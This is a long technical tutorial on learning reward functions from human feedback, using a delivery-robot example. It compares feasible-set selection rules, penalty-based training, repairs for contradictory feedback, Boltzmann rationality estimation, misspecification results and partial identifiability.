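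Suppose the only feedback is a demonstration of the detour in room one. In the feasible region, c ranges from 4/3 to 5 and d from 8 to 20. Some of these rewards favour the crossing in room two and others favour the detour, so the robot needs a rule for choosing one reward. Under the true weights, the crossing is worth 5 and the detour 4.

In the table, R is the feasible set, ΔΦᵢ is the feature difference in the i-th inequality, and ρ is the occupancy of the policy the robot will follow.

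| Rule | Formula | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any feasible reward | any w in R | one linear program | any point in the region |
| Maximum margin | the w in R with the largest minimum of w·ΔΦᵢ | one linear program | c = 5, d from 12 to 20 |
| Centre | the average of all w in R | usually sampling | c = 3.17, d = 14 |
| Worst-case regret | the ρ with the smallest maximum of shortfall(r, ρ) over R | repeated optimisation, including a hard search | detour, with a regret of at most 1.67 |

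The first rule is the most common. According to Lazzati and Metelli, most methods end up with an arbitrary feasible reward and treat it as the true one. This is harmless if the robot only has to imitate the demonstration in the same room. But in room two, the robot's choice would depend on how the solver breaks ties.

Maximum margin selects the reward that makes the observed choices as clear as possible. This looks more principled, but people also make choices that are nearly ties. The person's detour was worth only one more move than the edge, and the rule increases this lead to four by setting c to its upper limit. Fixing the length of the weights instead of setting m = 1 doesn't solve this. If the weights can have any sign, the maximum-margin solution is d = 0, c = 0.71 and m = −0.71, which rewards the robot for moving but not for the parcel. Lazzati and Metelli describe maximum margin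 as a heuristic for imitation, and it seems a poor basis for behaviour in a new room.

### The centre of the region

The centre, or centroid, is the average of all the feasible rewards:

r̄ = (1/volume of R)·∫ r dr, with the integral over R.

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) shows that planning with the centroid r̄ minimises average regret over R. The regret of a policy under r is the best possible return under r minus the policy's return. The first term is the same for every policy. The second is linear in r, so its average over R is the policy's return under r̄. The policy with the highest return under r̄ therefore has the lowest average regret.

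At the centroid, c = 3.17, so the detour is the better choice in room two. The average regret over the region is 0.38 for the detour and 0.55 for the crossing. For this person, whose c is 2, the detour loses 1 unit of return.

The result depends on the box. If the analyst had limited c to 4 instead of 5, the centre would be at c = 2.67 and the robot would cross. The choice of units matters too. If we measure everything in carpet cells, with c = 1, but keep the same set of rays, large values of c, measured in moves, lie closer together. The centre moves to m = 0.53 and d = 7.4, which is c = 1.9 and d = 14 in moves. The robot would again cross, although the feedback and the feasible rewards are the same.

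A uniform distribution over a box also favours some behaviours before any feedback arrives. In room one, detour is best in 44 percent of the rectangle and edge is never best. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the usual box, in which every state-action pair has a reward between −1 and 1, can have similar imbalances. They replace it with limits on values and advantages, chosen so that every deterministic policy is optimal for an equal volume of rewards.

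With these limits, the centroid has a simple formula. Calculating it for a large set of rewards normally requires sampling, but for an optimal demonstrator who always takes the same action in a given state, it is the following, up to shifting and scaling:

- 1 for the demonstrated action in each visited state
- 0 for every other action in those states
- 1/(number of actions) for every action in the remaining states

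An analyst can read this off the recorded trajectories without knowing how the environment works. The only risk is missing a state that the demonstrator sometimes visits. If there are n such states, and each appears in a trajectory with probability at least p, ln(n/δ)/p trajectories are enough to find them all with probability 1 − δ. For n = 50, p = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 70 trajectories.

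The formula rewards the robot for repeating what the person did. In a simulated grid where the arrow actions moved the agent the opposite way, an agent following the resulting policies mostly tried to repeat the demonstrator's actions. Giving every policy the same volume is also a strong assumption, since most possible policies make the agent wander aimlessly. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that the volumes may not stay equal in a new environment, and they use the assumption as a mathematical device, not as a claim about which rewards people have.

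### The smallest worst-case regret

The worst-case rule needs no distribution over rewards. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, introduced it for tasks with uncertain rewards. They took the criterion from the statistician Savage, who had suggested it without endorsing it. It has three stages:

1. Calculate a policy's regret under one reward: shortfall(r, ρ).
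2. Find the feasible reward under which this regret is largest.
3. Choose the policy for which that largest regret is smallest.

In room two, the three fixed choices compare as follows.

| Choice | Reward with the largest regret | Regret under that reward | Lowest possible return |
|---|---|---|---|
| detour | c = 4/3 | 1.67 | 0 |
| crossing | c = 5 | 2 | −2 |
| stay | c = 4/3, d = 20 | 13.67 | 0 |

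The last column shows a different rule, maximin, which chooses the policy with the highest guaranteed return. Maximin rates the detour and staying put as equally good, because if d is only 8, the delivery reward just offsets the penalties for moving. Regan and Boutilier prefer regret because it compares a policy's return with the best achievable under the same reward. Staying put gains little if the delivery is worth little, but loses a lot if the delivery is worth 20.

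Like the centre, the regret rule leads to the detour and loses 1 unit for this person, but it guarantees that the loss is at most 1.67 under any feasible reward. It also shows that the analyst still needs to find out whether c is above or below 3. The choice between the two delivery routes depends only on that, even though the range of d is more than three times as wide as the range of c.

If the robot can choose at random, the guarantee improves. Regan and Boutilier's method alternates between choosing a policy and finding the reward that is worst for it. In room two, it could go like this:

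1. Start with the crossing. Its worst reward has c = 5, where it loses 2.
2. Choose the best policy for that reward, which is the detour. Its worst reward has c = 4/3, where it loses 1.67.
3. Choose the best policy against both rewards. Taking the detour with probability 6/11 has an expected loss of 0.91 under each.
4. Look for a worse reward. There isn't one, so the search is over.

For this person, the expected loss falls from 1 to 0.55. A person might still find it odd that the robot picks its route at random.

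Choosing the policy takes a linear program. Finding the worst reward is much harder, because it means maximising a convex function, which can have many local maxima. Regan and Boutilier use a mixed-integer program with a yes-or-no variable for every state-action pair, so a 20-by-20 grid with five actions needs 2,000 of them. They also try dropping the yes-or-no restriction, which is faster and usually gives a close answer, but can underestimate the worst-case regret and make a policy look safer than it is.

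The rule also depends on the box, because the regret of the crossing would have no limit if c had no upper limit. It depends on the unit too. If we measure in carpet cells again, the largest regret is 1.25 for the detour and 0.4 for the crossing, so the robot crosses. Changing the unit changes how much weight each candidate person's losses receive, much as converting ratings to a common scale changes the weight of different raters.

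The centre and the worst-case rule can also lead to different routes. Suppose the person adds that crossing is better than staying in room one, which gives d ≥ 3c + 4. This removes many of the rewards with a high c. The centre moves to c = 2.65, so a robot that uses the centre crosses. But c = 5 is still possible if d is at least 19, so a robot that must choose one route by worst-case regret still takes the detour.

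### Choosing for a purpose

In their work on partial identifiability, Lazzati and Metelli apply the worst-case rule to any use of the reward. Let L(r, x) be the loss from output x if r is the true reward. They choose

x\* = the x with the smallest value of max L(r, x), with the maximum over r in R,

and report that smallest value as a measure of how uninformative the feedback is for the purpose. The output might be a policy, a reward function or a prediction.

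If we are choosing a reward function, the choice with the smallest worst-case loss may lie outside the feasible set. Suppose the feedback leaves only c = 1 and c = 5, and the loss is the distance from the true c. The best choice is then c = 3, which is 2 away from either value, even though the feedback rules it out.

Sometimes we want to estimate how much a person prefers one policy to another. We find the lowest and highest difference in return over the feasible set and report the midpoint, which can be wrong by at most half the range. In room two, the detour's return minus the crossing's is c − 3, which lies between −1.67 and 2. The midpoint is 0.17, and the error is at most 1.83. The true difference is −1.

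Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, accepts demonstrations with a suboptimality bound and comparisons between trajectories or between policies. Both searches are convex, and the computing time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. In a small simulation with six items of feedback, the difference lay between −0.62 and 1.02. Rob-ReL returned 0.2, with a possible error of up to 0.82, and the true value was 0.39. An arbitrary feasible reward could have been wrong by up to 1.64. Because the range includes both positive and negative values, the six items of feedback, though correct, didn't determine which policy the person preferred.

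### Penalties for neural networks

Shi and Knox note that half-spaces and centres make sense only for linear rewards. If a neural network computes the reward, the parameters that satisfy the constraints don't form a region with flat sides, so researchers turn each constraint into a penalty and minimise the total. Metz and colleagues use squared error for ratings and descriptions, and cross-entropy (the Bradley–Terry loss) for all the inequalities. Kim and colleagues use a squared hinge, which is zero when the constraint holds.

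In the table, "gap" means the left side of the constraint minus the right side.

| Penalty | Formula | Gap of −2 | Gap of 0 | Gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| squared error (equalities) | gap² | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| cross-entropy (inequalities) | −log σ(gap) | 2.13 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| squared hinge (inequalities) | max(0, −gap)² | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Cross-entropy avoids the zero reward without extra help, because a gap of 0 still costs 0.69 and training can reduce this by separating the two trajectories. The squared hinge doesn't, since a constant reward satisfies the inequalities and costs nothing. Kim and colleagues therefore add the baseline objective to the loss:

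loss = −(demonstrators' lead over the baseline) + λ₁·(penalty for exceeding the limits ε_k) + λ₂·(penalty for a ceiling that is too low).

A second network computes the ceiling v, which is the upper bound on achievable returns from the linear program for demonstrations. The last penalty is the average of max(0, r(s, a) + γ·v(s′) − v(s))² over the recorded steps, where v(s′) is the expected ceiling in the next state. Because this penalty covers only recorded steps, an unrecorded route could have a return above the ceiling without any penalty.

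A penalty of this kind usually allows the network to violate the constraint slightly. Suppose exceeding a demonstrator's limit by x increases the lead over the baseline by g·x. The loss then changes by −g·x + λx², which is lowest at x = g/(2λ). A larger λ makes the violation smaller but never zero. For the small grid, Kim and colleagues avoid the violation by solving the linear program directly. A 20-by-20 grid with five actions has 2,400 unknowns (2,000 rewards and 400 ceilings), few enough for a modern solver to handle easily.

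When feedback types share a network, the units of reward affect how much weight each type gets in training. Suppose someone rates the detour 8 when its return is 4. The squared error is 16, about the same as the total cross-entropy of seven or eight comparisons that the network gets wrong by 2. If we multiply the ratings and rewards by 10, the squared error grows a hundredfold, but the cross-entropy of each wrong comparison grows only about tenfold. The network would then fit the ratings at the expense of the comparisons. Metz and colleagues avoid this by training a separate network for each feedback type and combining their predictions afterwards, although the outputs still have to be on a common scale.

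### Constraints around a likelihood

Arenz and Neumann combine the two approaches. They use maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning for the demonstrations and add comparisons, star ratings (with unknown thresholds) and known rewards as hard constraints. The demonstrations then determine which reward is chosen from those the other feedback allows. The zero reward is no longer a good solution, because it predicts random behaviour and the demonstrations are purposeful. The likelihood also sets the scale of the reward, since doubling the weights predicts more consistent choices. This scale could conflict with known rewards, because fitting a careless demonstrator gives smaller weights than the known rewards require.

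To solve the problem, Arenz and Neumann use the alternating direction method of multipliers, which repeats three steps:

1. Adjust the weights to explain the demonstrations, with a penalty for violated constraints.
2. Move the rating thresholds to their best positions, for which there is a formula.
3. Raise the price of every constraint that the weights still violate.

Because the Lagrange multipliers keep rising, the solution can satisfy the constraints without an infinite penalty. A constraint whose multiplier is zero at the end had no effect, which is how the researchers could count the comparisons that mattered.

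In the 8-by-8 grid, the algorithm started with two demonstrations and then received one other type of feedback. Comparisons, known rewards, and ratings each brought the learned reward close to the true one. On a 32-by-32 grid with tens of thousands of comparisons and ratings, the method took 40 to 60 times as long as learning from the demonstrations alone. All the feedback was consistent with one true reward, so the experiments don't show what happens when the constraints conflict.

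Baur and colleagues use no hard constraints. Their method, MAVRL, estimates a probability distribution over rewards, which gives both an average reward and how uncertain that average is. In their grid world, demonstrations gave confident estimates along the expert's path but left much of the grid uncertain. Comparisons covered more of the grid but could overrate cells that trajectories often passed through on the way to the goal. Ratings reliably identified the goal, and stops identified places to avoid. With all four types together, the estimate closely matched the true reward, including in places where each type alone had left it uncertain or wrong.

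## Contradictory feedback and wrong assumptions about the person

Suppose the person in room one redirects the robot from "across" to "edge". Later, when asked to compare "across" with "detour", they click on "across" by mistake. The correction gives 2c ≥ 3m and the click gives 3c ≤ 4m. With m = 1, c would have to be at least 3/2 and at most 4/3, so the feasible set is empty.

A linear-programming solver proves this by finding multiples of the constraints that add up to something false. Here it can take the click twice and the correction three times:

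2·(4m − 3c) + 3·(2c − 3m) ≥ 0, or m ≤ 0.

The proof also identifies the conflicting items. When the set is empty, some group of at most n + 1 inequalities conflicts, where n is the number of unknown weights. This limit holds however much feedback there is. In the plane with m = 1, the limit is three inequalities.

The contradiction depends on the assumption that the person dislikes extra moves. If we instead allow weights of any sign and fix only the length of the weight vector, weights proportional to c = −1.4 and m = −1 satisfy both constraints. A solver could return them without warning, and the robot would earn points for wandering on the carpet.

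### Repairing an empty set

The standard repair lets each constraint be violated by some slack and minimises the total slack. With m = 1, the click needs a slack of 3c − 4 when c is above 4/3, and the correction needs 3 − 2c when c is below 1.5. The total is smallest at c = 4/3, where the click holds and the correction is violated by 1/3. At c = 1.5, where only the correction holds, the total is 1/2. The method therefore satisfies the mistaken click and violates the true constraint. The true weights need a total slack of 2, six times as much as the solution.

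The solution follows the click because the click's two routes differ by three carpet cells, while the correction's differ by only two. Slack depends on how much the routes differ, not on how likely the person was to make a mistake. A second identical correction would move the solution to c = 1.5, and so would penalizing slack on clicks less than two thirds as much as slack on corrections. Lower penalties make sense for types of feedback that people often get wrong.

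We could instead drop as few items of feedback as possible. If one click contradicts one correction, this gives a tie, but the statement that a carpet cell is as bad as two moves, give or take half a move, would break the tie in favour of the correction. We should count items rather than inequalities, because one careless demonstration can produce many false inequalities.

Finding the largest consistent subset of linear inequalities is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. The problem is manageable when there are few unknowns. With two unknowns, a hundred constraints divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions, and a computer can check each one, but with ten unknowns there can be about 19 trillion regions.

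The last repair replaces constraints with probabilities. At β = 1, the person had a 12 percent chance of clicking on across, so the click is weak evidence against the true weights and doesn't rule them out.

| Repair | Result (m = 1) | Is c = 2 still possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest total slack | c = 4/3 | no |
| Smallest total squared slack | c = 1.38 | no |
| Drop the correction | c ≤ 4/3 | no |
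| Drop the click | c ≥ 1.5 | yes |
| Boltzmann model, β = 1 | c = 1.23 is most likely | yes, 41% as likely as the peak |

The Boltzmann model's best guess is the worst in the table, except for part of the region that remains when the correction is dropped. But the model recovers easily. If the person then demonstrates the detour, c = 2 becomes 86 percent as likely as c = 1.23, with d = 12 in both cases.

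The effect of a single mistaken click depends heavily on β. At β = 5, the true weights give the click a probability of only one in 22,000. Assuming a fixed error rate limits this effect. Metz and colleagues describe earlier work by Christiano and colleagues (2017) that assumed people mislabel 10 percent of comparisons. If errors are equally likely for all pairs, one wrong click can make the true reward at most nine times less likely relative to any other. But this assumes people are as likely to choose a disastrous route over a good one as to choose the slightly worse of two nearly equal routes, and they surely make the second mistake more often.

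### When nothing contradicts the mistake

An analyst who gets an empty set at least knows that something is wrong, but a wrong assumption can also leave a nonempty set that excludes the true weights. Suppose the only feedback is the detour demonstration and the mistaken stop from earlier, which the analyst read as "standing still is better than continuing" (d ≤ 2c + 2m). The demonstration requires d ≥ 8m, so c must be at least 3m. This leaves a triangle with corners at (c, d) = (3, 8), (5, 8) and (5, 12), which covers 4 percent of the rectangle, compared with 44 percent for the demonstration alone. The true weights are outside this triangle, even though its small size makes them look precisely known.

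In room two, every reward in the triangle makes the detour at least as good as the crossing, so the worst-case rule guarantees that taking the detour loses nothing. But the person actually loses 1.

More correct feedback can make this worse. If the person truthfully says that they prefer edge to staying put, we get d ≥ c + 7m, which leaves only one point, c = 5 and d = 12. This value of c is just the upper limit that the analyst chose for the rectangle, but the three items of feedback, two of them true, seem to determine the reward completely.

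A small feasible set shows that few rewards are consistent with the feedback, but not that the true reward is one of them. *Learner and Teacher Perspectives on Learning Rewards*, by Larian, Belsare and colleagues, measures ambiguity by the volume of the feasible region. In the paper's 2-by-3 grid, the true reward was inside the region for all four types of feedback tested, so a smaller region did mean better knowledge of the reward. False constraints can shrink the region while excluding the true reward, so measured ambiguity can fall even when the learner is wrong.

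They also let the robot judge whether it has enough feedback, by estimating its regret under rewards sampled from its own beliefs. A robot that trusted the stop completely would sample only from the triangle, estimate zero regret for the detour in room two, and conclude that it needed no more feedback.

Baur and colleagues interpret stops in a way that avoids this error. In their model, the more reward the robot wastes compared with the best available actions, the more likely the person is to stop it. If the waste so far adds up to W, the chance of a stop at that step is 1 − exp(−λW), where λ sets how unforgiving the person is. Older waste can count for less. With λ = 1 and W = 1, the chance is 63 percent. A stop then means that the robot could have done better, which is true of across. It doesn't mean that standing still would have been better.

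### Estimating how reliable the person is

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens when a learner assumes the wrong β. Its experiments simulated demonstrations, comparisons and stops in grid worlds where the reward depended on the colours of the cells. One version of the learner assumed β = 1, another knew the true β, and a third estimated it from the simulated person's feedback on four known reward functions, with five items of feedback for each. The learner then received five items of feedback about an unknown reward.

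The learner that estimated β did about as well as the one that knew it. When people were very unreliable, both did much better than the learner that assumed β = 1. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. If a choice falls short of the best option by x under the true reward, the model gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−βx), so the true reward loses credibility exponentially as the assumed β increases.

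When β is low, the true reward is not always among the most likely ones, even if the person never errs. In room one at β = 1, the true weights give the best route, the detour, a probability of 66 percent, while d = 20 and c = 5 give it 98 percent. Ghosal and colleagues also argue that a low β is harmless when the person never errs, because the true reward would then always be among the most likely, but their proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. Their advice to choose a low β when in doubt still seems sound, because a low β mostly makes the learner slower to commit. It can do more harm when the learner uses β to decide what to ask.

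We estimate β as the value that makes the calibration answers most probable. In the Boltzmann model, this is the value at which the expected return equals the person's average return. Suppose we tell someone the weights are (12, 2, 1) and ask them ten times for the best route in room one. They choose detour seven times, edge twice and across once. Their average return is 3.6, which gives β ≈ 1.1.

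If the person chooses the detour all ten times, the estimate of β is infinite and the learner goes back to hard constraints. Yet someone with β = 2 would choose the detour all ten times about 24 percent of the time. With so little data, it would be wise to cap β.

People give some types of feedback more reliably than others, so each type needs its own estimate of β. In a study with seven people, Ghosal and colleagues made demonstrations hard by using slippery controls, while comparisons were easy. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers estimated β from four of these functions and tested the result on the fifth. Estimating β helped with demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The sample was very small, and the researchers gave participants their goals. People may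 be more or less careful when the goals are their own.

A fitted β can also absorb some errors that aren't random. Ghosal and colleagues simulated three biases:

- Myopic people cared too little about later rewards.
- People with an extremal bias paid attention mainly to the most intense moments.
- Optimists and pessimists misjudged how likely good outcomes were.

Fitting β reduced regret for the first two biases but not for the third, and a learner that knew the exact bias often did much better. The best-fitting β was similar across reward functions for myopia, so calibration on one goal was useful for another, but it varied more for optimism. With extreme myopia (a discount factor of 0.1), the Boltzmann model described the behaviour well but did so equally well for nearly every candidate reward, so a good fit did little to identify the right one.

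### Errors that remain with unlimited data

More feedback averages out random slips. To find out which wrong assumptions still matter after that, Skalse and Abate (2022) suppose in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that we know the person's policy exactly. The person turns the true reward r\* into behaviour by some rule g, but the algorithm assumes a rule f, so it infers a reward r̂ for which f(r̂) = g(r\*). Skalse and Abate then ask whether r̂ has the same optimal policies as r\* or, more strictly, whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

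If f assumes optimal behaviour, neither the right optimal policies nor the full ranking of policies is guaranteed under any misspecification. The Boltzmann model still recovers the right optimal policies as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. Suppose someone takes detour 40 percent of the time and each of the other three routes 20 percent. An algorithm that uses this model and gives each route its own reward will correctly rank detour first, but wrongly rank the other three as equal. The Boltzmann model can have the wrong β and still recover the full ranking, but it tolerates no other error.

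This seems to conflict with the results of Ghosal and colleagues, but they gave the learner only five items of feedback. With so few, β determines how strongly each answer counts against the learner's prior. Unlimited data gives the exact choice probabilities, which determine the product of β and the weights. Assuming β = 5 when it is actually 1 then makes every weight five times too small, which doesn't change the robot's behaviour.

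That only works if the weights can shrink, but in the robot example we fixed m = 1. Suppose the person prefers detour to across 88 percent of the time, so β·(3c − 4) = 2. With β = 1 this correctly gives c = 2, but with β = 5 it gives c = 1.47. We should therefore fix m or β, but not both. If the person also prefers edge to across 73 percent of the time, β·(2c − 3) = 1, and the two equations together give c = 2 and β = 1.

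The same problem arises between feedback types. If comparisons have β = 1, demonstrations have β = 5, and the algorithm uses 1 for both, the reward differences it infers from demonstrations will be five times as large as those it infers from comparisons, so no single reward scale fits both.

A wrong discount factor is a more serious problem. Suppose the person has the true weights but discounts with γ = 0.9, while the analyst assumes γ = 1. If the carpet cells on the across route come last, across is worth 0.43 to this person and the detour 0.04, because delivery comes so late on the detour. They click on across deliberately, and will do so every time we ask. The analyst again infers c ≤ 4/3m.

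Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that even a tiny error in the discount factor γ can matter. We can see why by giving each state s an arbitrary number Φ(s) and adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from s to s′. These additions cancel for a person who discounts by γ, so they don't affect that person's behaviour. But for an algorithm that uses γ′ instead, each step leaves a remainder of (γ − γ′)·Φ(s′), which outweighs the original reward if Φ is large enough.

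The error between two rewards ranges from 0, if they rank all policies the same way, to 1, if their rankings are reversed. However close γ′ is to γ, no error limit below 0.5 holds for every reward. The same is true if the algorithm has slightly wrong transition probabilities.

These are worst cases over all possible rewards. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the set of rewards could remove these cases, as long as the set still includes the true reward. The delivery robot's three weights can't represent an arbitrary Φ, and a person with γ = 0.95 would still choose the detour.

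They also show that small errors in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred reward when the person barely cares about the outcome. For example, if the weights are (0.012, 0.002, 0.001) and β = 1, the person chooses detour 25.04 percent of the time. Reversing all three signs only lowers this to 24.96 percent, so it takes millions of choices to tell these opposite goals apart.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They identify assumptions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, so improving the model is worth the effort. Skalse and Abate object that these assumptions require a single best-fitting reward, which rarely exists. They also criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error by the distance between reward functions. By that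 measure, (12, 2, 1) is far from (24, 4, 2), though both lead to the same behaviour, while the two tiny reward functions above are very close.

All these models treat the person's skill as fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning to act well. If we know only that their average regret shrinks to zero, we can in general infer only their preferred action in each state, not how they rank the others. Assumptions closer to Boltzmann rationality let us bound the error in the inferred reward by an amount that depends on how often the learner visits each state. But the paper points out that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational learner would already have to know the value of every action. In practice, we should probably use a lower β for a person's first demonstrations than for their later ones.

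### Several people in one feasible set

When feedback comes from several people, a contradiction may not be a mistake. Suppose Anna has the true weights and Ben has the same weights except that c = 0.5, because he doesn't much mind the carpet. Asked to choose between detour and across, Anna picks detour (3c ≥ 4m) and Ben picks across (3c ≤ 4m). Both are right about what they want. If we pool their answers, the feasible set shrinks to the line c = (4/3)m instead of becoming empty, which looks like an exact measurement of a weight that neither of them has.

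A Boltzmann model would attribute the disagreement to unreliability. Suppose 70 percent of people are like Anna, 30 percent are like Ben, and nobody ever errs. The pooled data look like one person who chooses detour 70 percent of the time. At β = 1 this gives c = 1.62, which lies between the two groups' weights. The result would be the same however strongly Ben preferred across, as long as he still preferred it, because the percentages reflect only how many people chose each option.

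We can distinguish disagreement from noise by asking each person the same question more than once. Anna and Ben repeat their own answers, while an unreliable person sometimes switches. This works only if the data record who gave each answer.

The method of Kim and colleagues accepts many demonstrators but assumes they share one true reward. We could still include Ben by allowing his route to fall short by up to 2, which is how far it falls short under Anna's weights. That keeps her weights in the set, but it treats his preference as a lack of skill.

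The alternative is to keep one feasible set per person, so that the robot can look for behaviour that suits everyone. Anna and Ben's disagreement matters in room one but not in room two, where both want the robot to cross the carpet. In room one, someone has to decide whose preference counts for more, because no amount of feedback about the routes can settle that.

### Are constraints a model of the person?

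Kim and colleagues call their feasible-set approach "model-free" because it limits how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal without assigning probabilities to their choices. They object that maximum-likelihood methods tend to give frequent behaviour a high reward even when it isn't optimal.

Researchers who prefer likelihoods can reply that a hard constraint is itself a model of the person, with β set to infinity. Metz and colleagues describe their baseline experiments in these terms. On this view, researchers who use constraints are still choosing a value for β, and it is the highest possible one. Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β is more harmful than underestimating it. The results of Skalse and Abate also favour the Boltzmann model over the assumption of optimal behaviour.

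This reply works against hard constraints, but less well against constraints with a declared limit. Suppose we ask the person 100 times to choose between "detour" and "across", and they pick "detour" 88 times.

- Hard constraints from all the answers give c = 4/3, as if the person were indifferent.
- If we allow each answer to fall short by up to 2, c can be anywhere from 2/3 to 2. This includes the true value, but asking another 1,000 times wouldn't narrow the range.
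- The Boltzmann model with β = 1 gives c = 2.

The Boltzmann model learns more because it uses the frequencies, but this helps only if they reflect reward as the model assumes. For the person who discounts with γ = 0.9, they don't. Declaring a limit requires less knowledge of the person, but it is still an assumption about them, and too strict a limit excludes the true reward. Limits are therefore suitable when the analyst knows how bad a mistake can be. If calibration data show how often people make mistakes of each size, the analyst can use a likelihood.

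### Checks to run

**Held-out feedback.** The analyst can set some feedback aside and test whether the feasible rewards predict it. The most useful questions are those for which every feasible reward implies the same answer. In the triangle left by the demonstration and the mistaken stop, every reward ranks staying put above across. The real person prefers across, and at β = 1 will choose it over staying put 88 percent of the time.

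One surprising answer could be a slip. If the feasible set were right and people gave the predicted answer 88 percent of the time, four or more surprises in ten independent questions would happen only about 2 percent of the time. The questions should include other types of feedback and other rooms, because a systematic bias can affect held-out answers in the same way as the rest. For the person who discounts, for example, further comparisons of detour and across would all be consistent with the wrong c.

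One way to look for the faulty feedback is to leave out one type at a time. With only a demonstration and a stop, this check can't show which is at fault, since removing either enlarges the set. Suppose we also have the description (1.5m ≤ c ≤ 2.5m) and a comparison in which the person prefers across to staying put (d ≥ 3c + 4m). No weights satisfy all four. The contradiction remains if we leave out the demonstration, the description or the comparison, but leaving out the stop gives a region that covers 10 percent of the rectangle and includes the true weights.

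Baur and colleagues provide some evidence about which types of feedback can do the most damage. They corrupted one type at a time by simulating feedback that was noisier than their model assumed, or different in some other way. The table shows how much of its original performance the robot kept in two grid worlds, averaged over ten runs.

| Corrupted type | Cliff grid: that type alone | Cliff grid: all four types | Sparse grid: that type alone | Sparse grid: all four types |
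|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Demonstrations | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Ratings | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Stops | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| All of them | – | 0.43 | – | 0.50 |

The other types of feedback made up for bad comparisons, ratings or stops, but not for bad demonstrations. Corrupting everything was no worse than corrupting the demonstrations alone. The amounts of feedback may partly explain this. Each grid had 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops but only one demonstration, so a bad demonstration had no good ones to offset it. The averages are also uncertain, with standard errors of up to 17 points on a 100-point scale. Still, demonstrations seem a sensible type to leave out first.

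Usually only a few constraints, called the binding constraints, determine the answer. A solver returns a multiplier for each constraint, which shows how much the result would change if we loosened that constraint slightly. In the triangle, the smallest possible c is 3. Loosening the stop to d ≤ 2c + 3 lowers this to 2.5, and so does loosening the demonstration's d ≥ 8 to d ≥ 7. The correction from across to edge (c ≥ 1.5) has a multiplier of zero, so there is no point in rechecking it.

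The largest possible c is 5, where the binding constraint is the edge of the rectangle, which the analyst set. If raising that limit to 10 changes what the robot does, its behaviour depends on a number that didn't come from the person's feedback. For the stop, the analyst can check the recording to see what was happening in the room when the person pressed the button.

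## What unlimited feedback cannot determine

The analyst cannot tell some reward functions apart, even if the person answers unlimited questions without making a mistake and the analyst interprets every answer correctly.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) describes a type of feedback as a function f that turns a reward function into data. For demonstrations, f(r) is the policy that a person with reward r follows, and for comparisons, it is the ordering of all trajectories under r. If f(r₁) = f(r₂), no amount of this feedback can distinguish r₁ from r₂. Even after unlimited feedback, the feasible set therefore contains every reward function that produces the same data as the true one.

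Whether this matters depends on what we want to compute from the reward. If we call that g(r), the feedback is sufficient when

f(r₁) = f(r₂) always implies g(r₁) = g(r₂).

For example, a demonstration of the detour can't rule out the weights d = 9 and c = 5. But these weights also favour the detour, so the ambiguity is harmless as long as the robot stays in room one and the detour stays open.

### Potential shaping

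The earlier example of a wrong discount factor added γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from s to s′. This change, which produces a new reward r′, is known as potential shaping, and the number Φ(s) is the state's potential. (It shares a letter with the feature vector Φ(ξ) but is unrelated.)

The robot gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays the potential of the state it leaves. Over three steps, the additions to the return are

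[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Each state in the middle appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. For a trajectory of n steps,

r′(ξ) = r(ξ) + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Two trajectories with the same first and last states therefore get the same addition, and comparing them can't reveal the change. If γ is below 1, this holds only if they also have the same length or end in a state with potential 0.

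Suppose the potential is 0 at the robot's starting point, 0 at the destination and 12 everywhere in between. With γ = 1, the robot earns 12 for setting off, and the drop in potential at the destination cancels the 12 it earns for delivering. All four routes in room one keep their returns, so even a complete ordering of them can't distinguish a reward for delivering from a reward for setting off. But a robot that takes one step and stops now earns 11, more than the 4 it gets for the detour. We could detect the problem by asking the person to compare staying put with taking one step and stopping, because they prefer staying put.

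This loophole exists only because the task ends while the robot is in a state with a positive potential. If the task never ends and γ is below 1, shaping subtracts 12(1 − γ) from the reward at every step the robot stands still in such a state, and the discounted sum of these penalties exactly cancels the bonus for setting off. Shaping then lowers Q(s, a) and V(s) by the same amount, Φ(s), so it changes neither the advantage of any action nor the best policy.

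Shaping also explains why d cancels when we compare two routes that deliver. With γ = 1, the delivery reward has the same form as a shaping term with potential d at the destination and 0 elsewhere. Skalse and colleagues don't count this as shaping, because they require a potential of 0 wherever the task ends. Comparing a route that delivers with stay, which ends somewhere else, does reveal d.

The robot's three weights can't represent a reward given on departure, but a neural network or a table with a separate reward for every step can.

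### What each type leaves open

Skalse and colleagues let every combination of state, action and next state have its own reward. Besides shaping, they consider several other changes:

- **Scaling:** multiplying all rewards by the same positive number.
- **Redistribution:** moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward.
- **Order-preserving changes:** altering the rewards of single steps without changing their order or moving any reward to or from zero.
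- **Optimality-preserving changes:** altering the rewards in any way that keeps the same actions best in every state.

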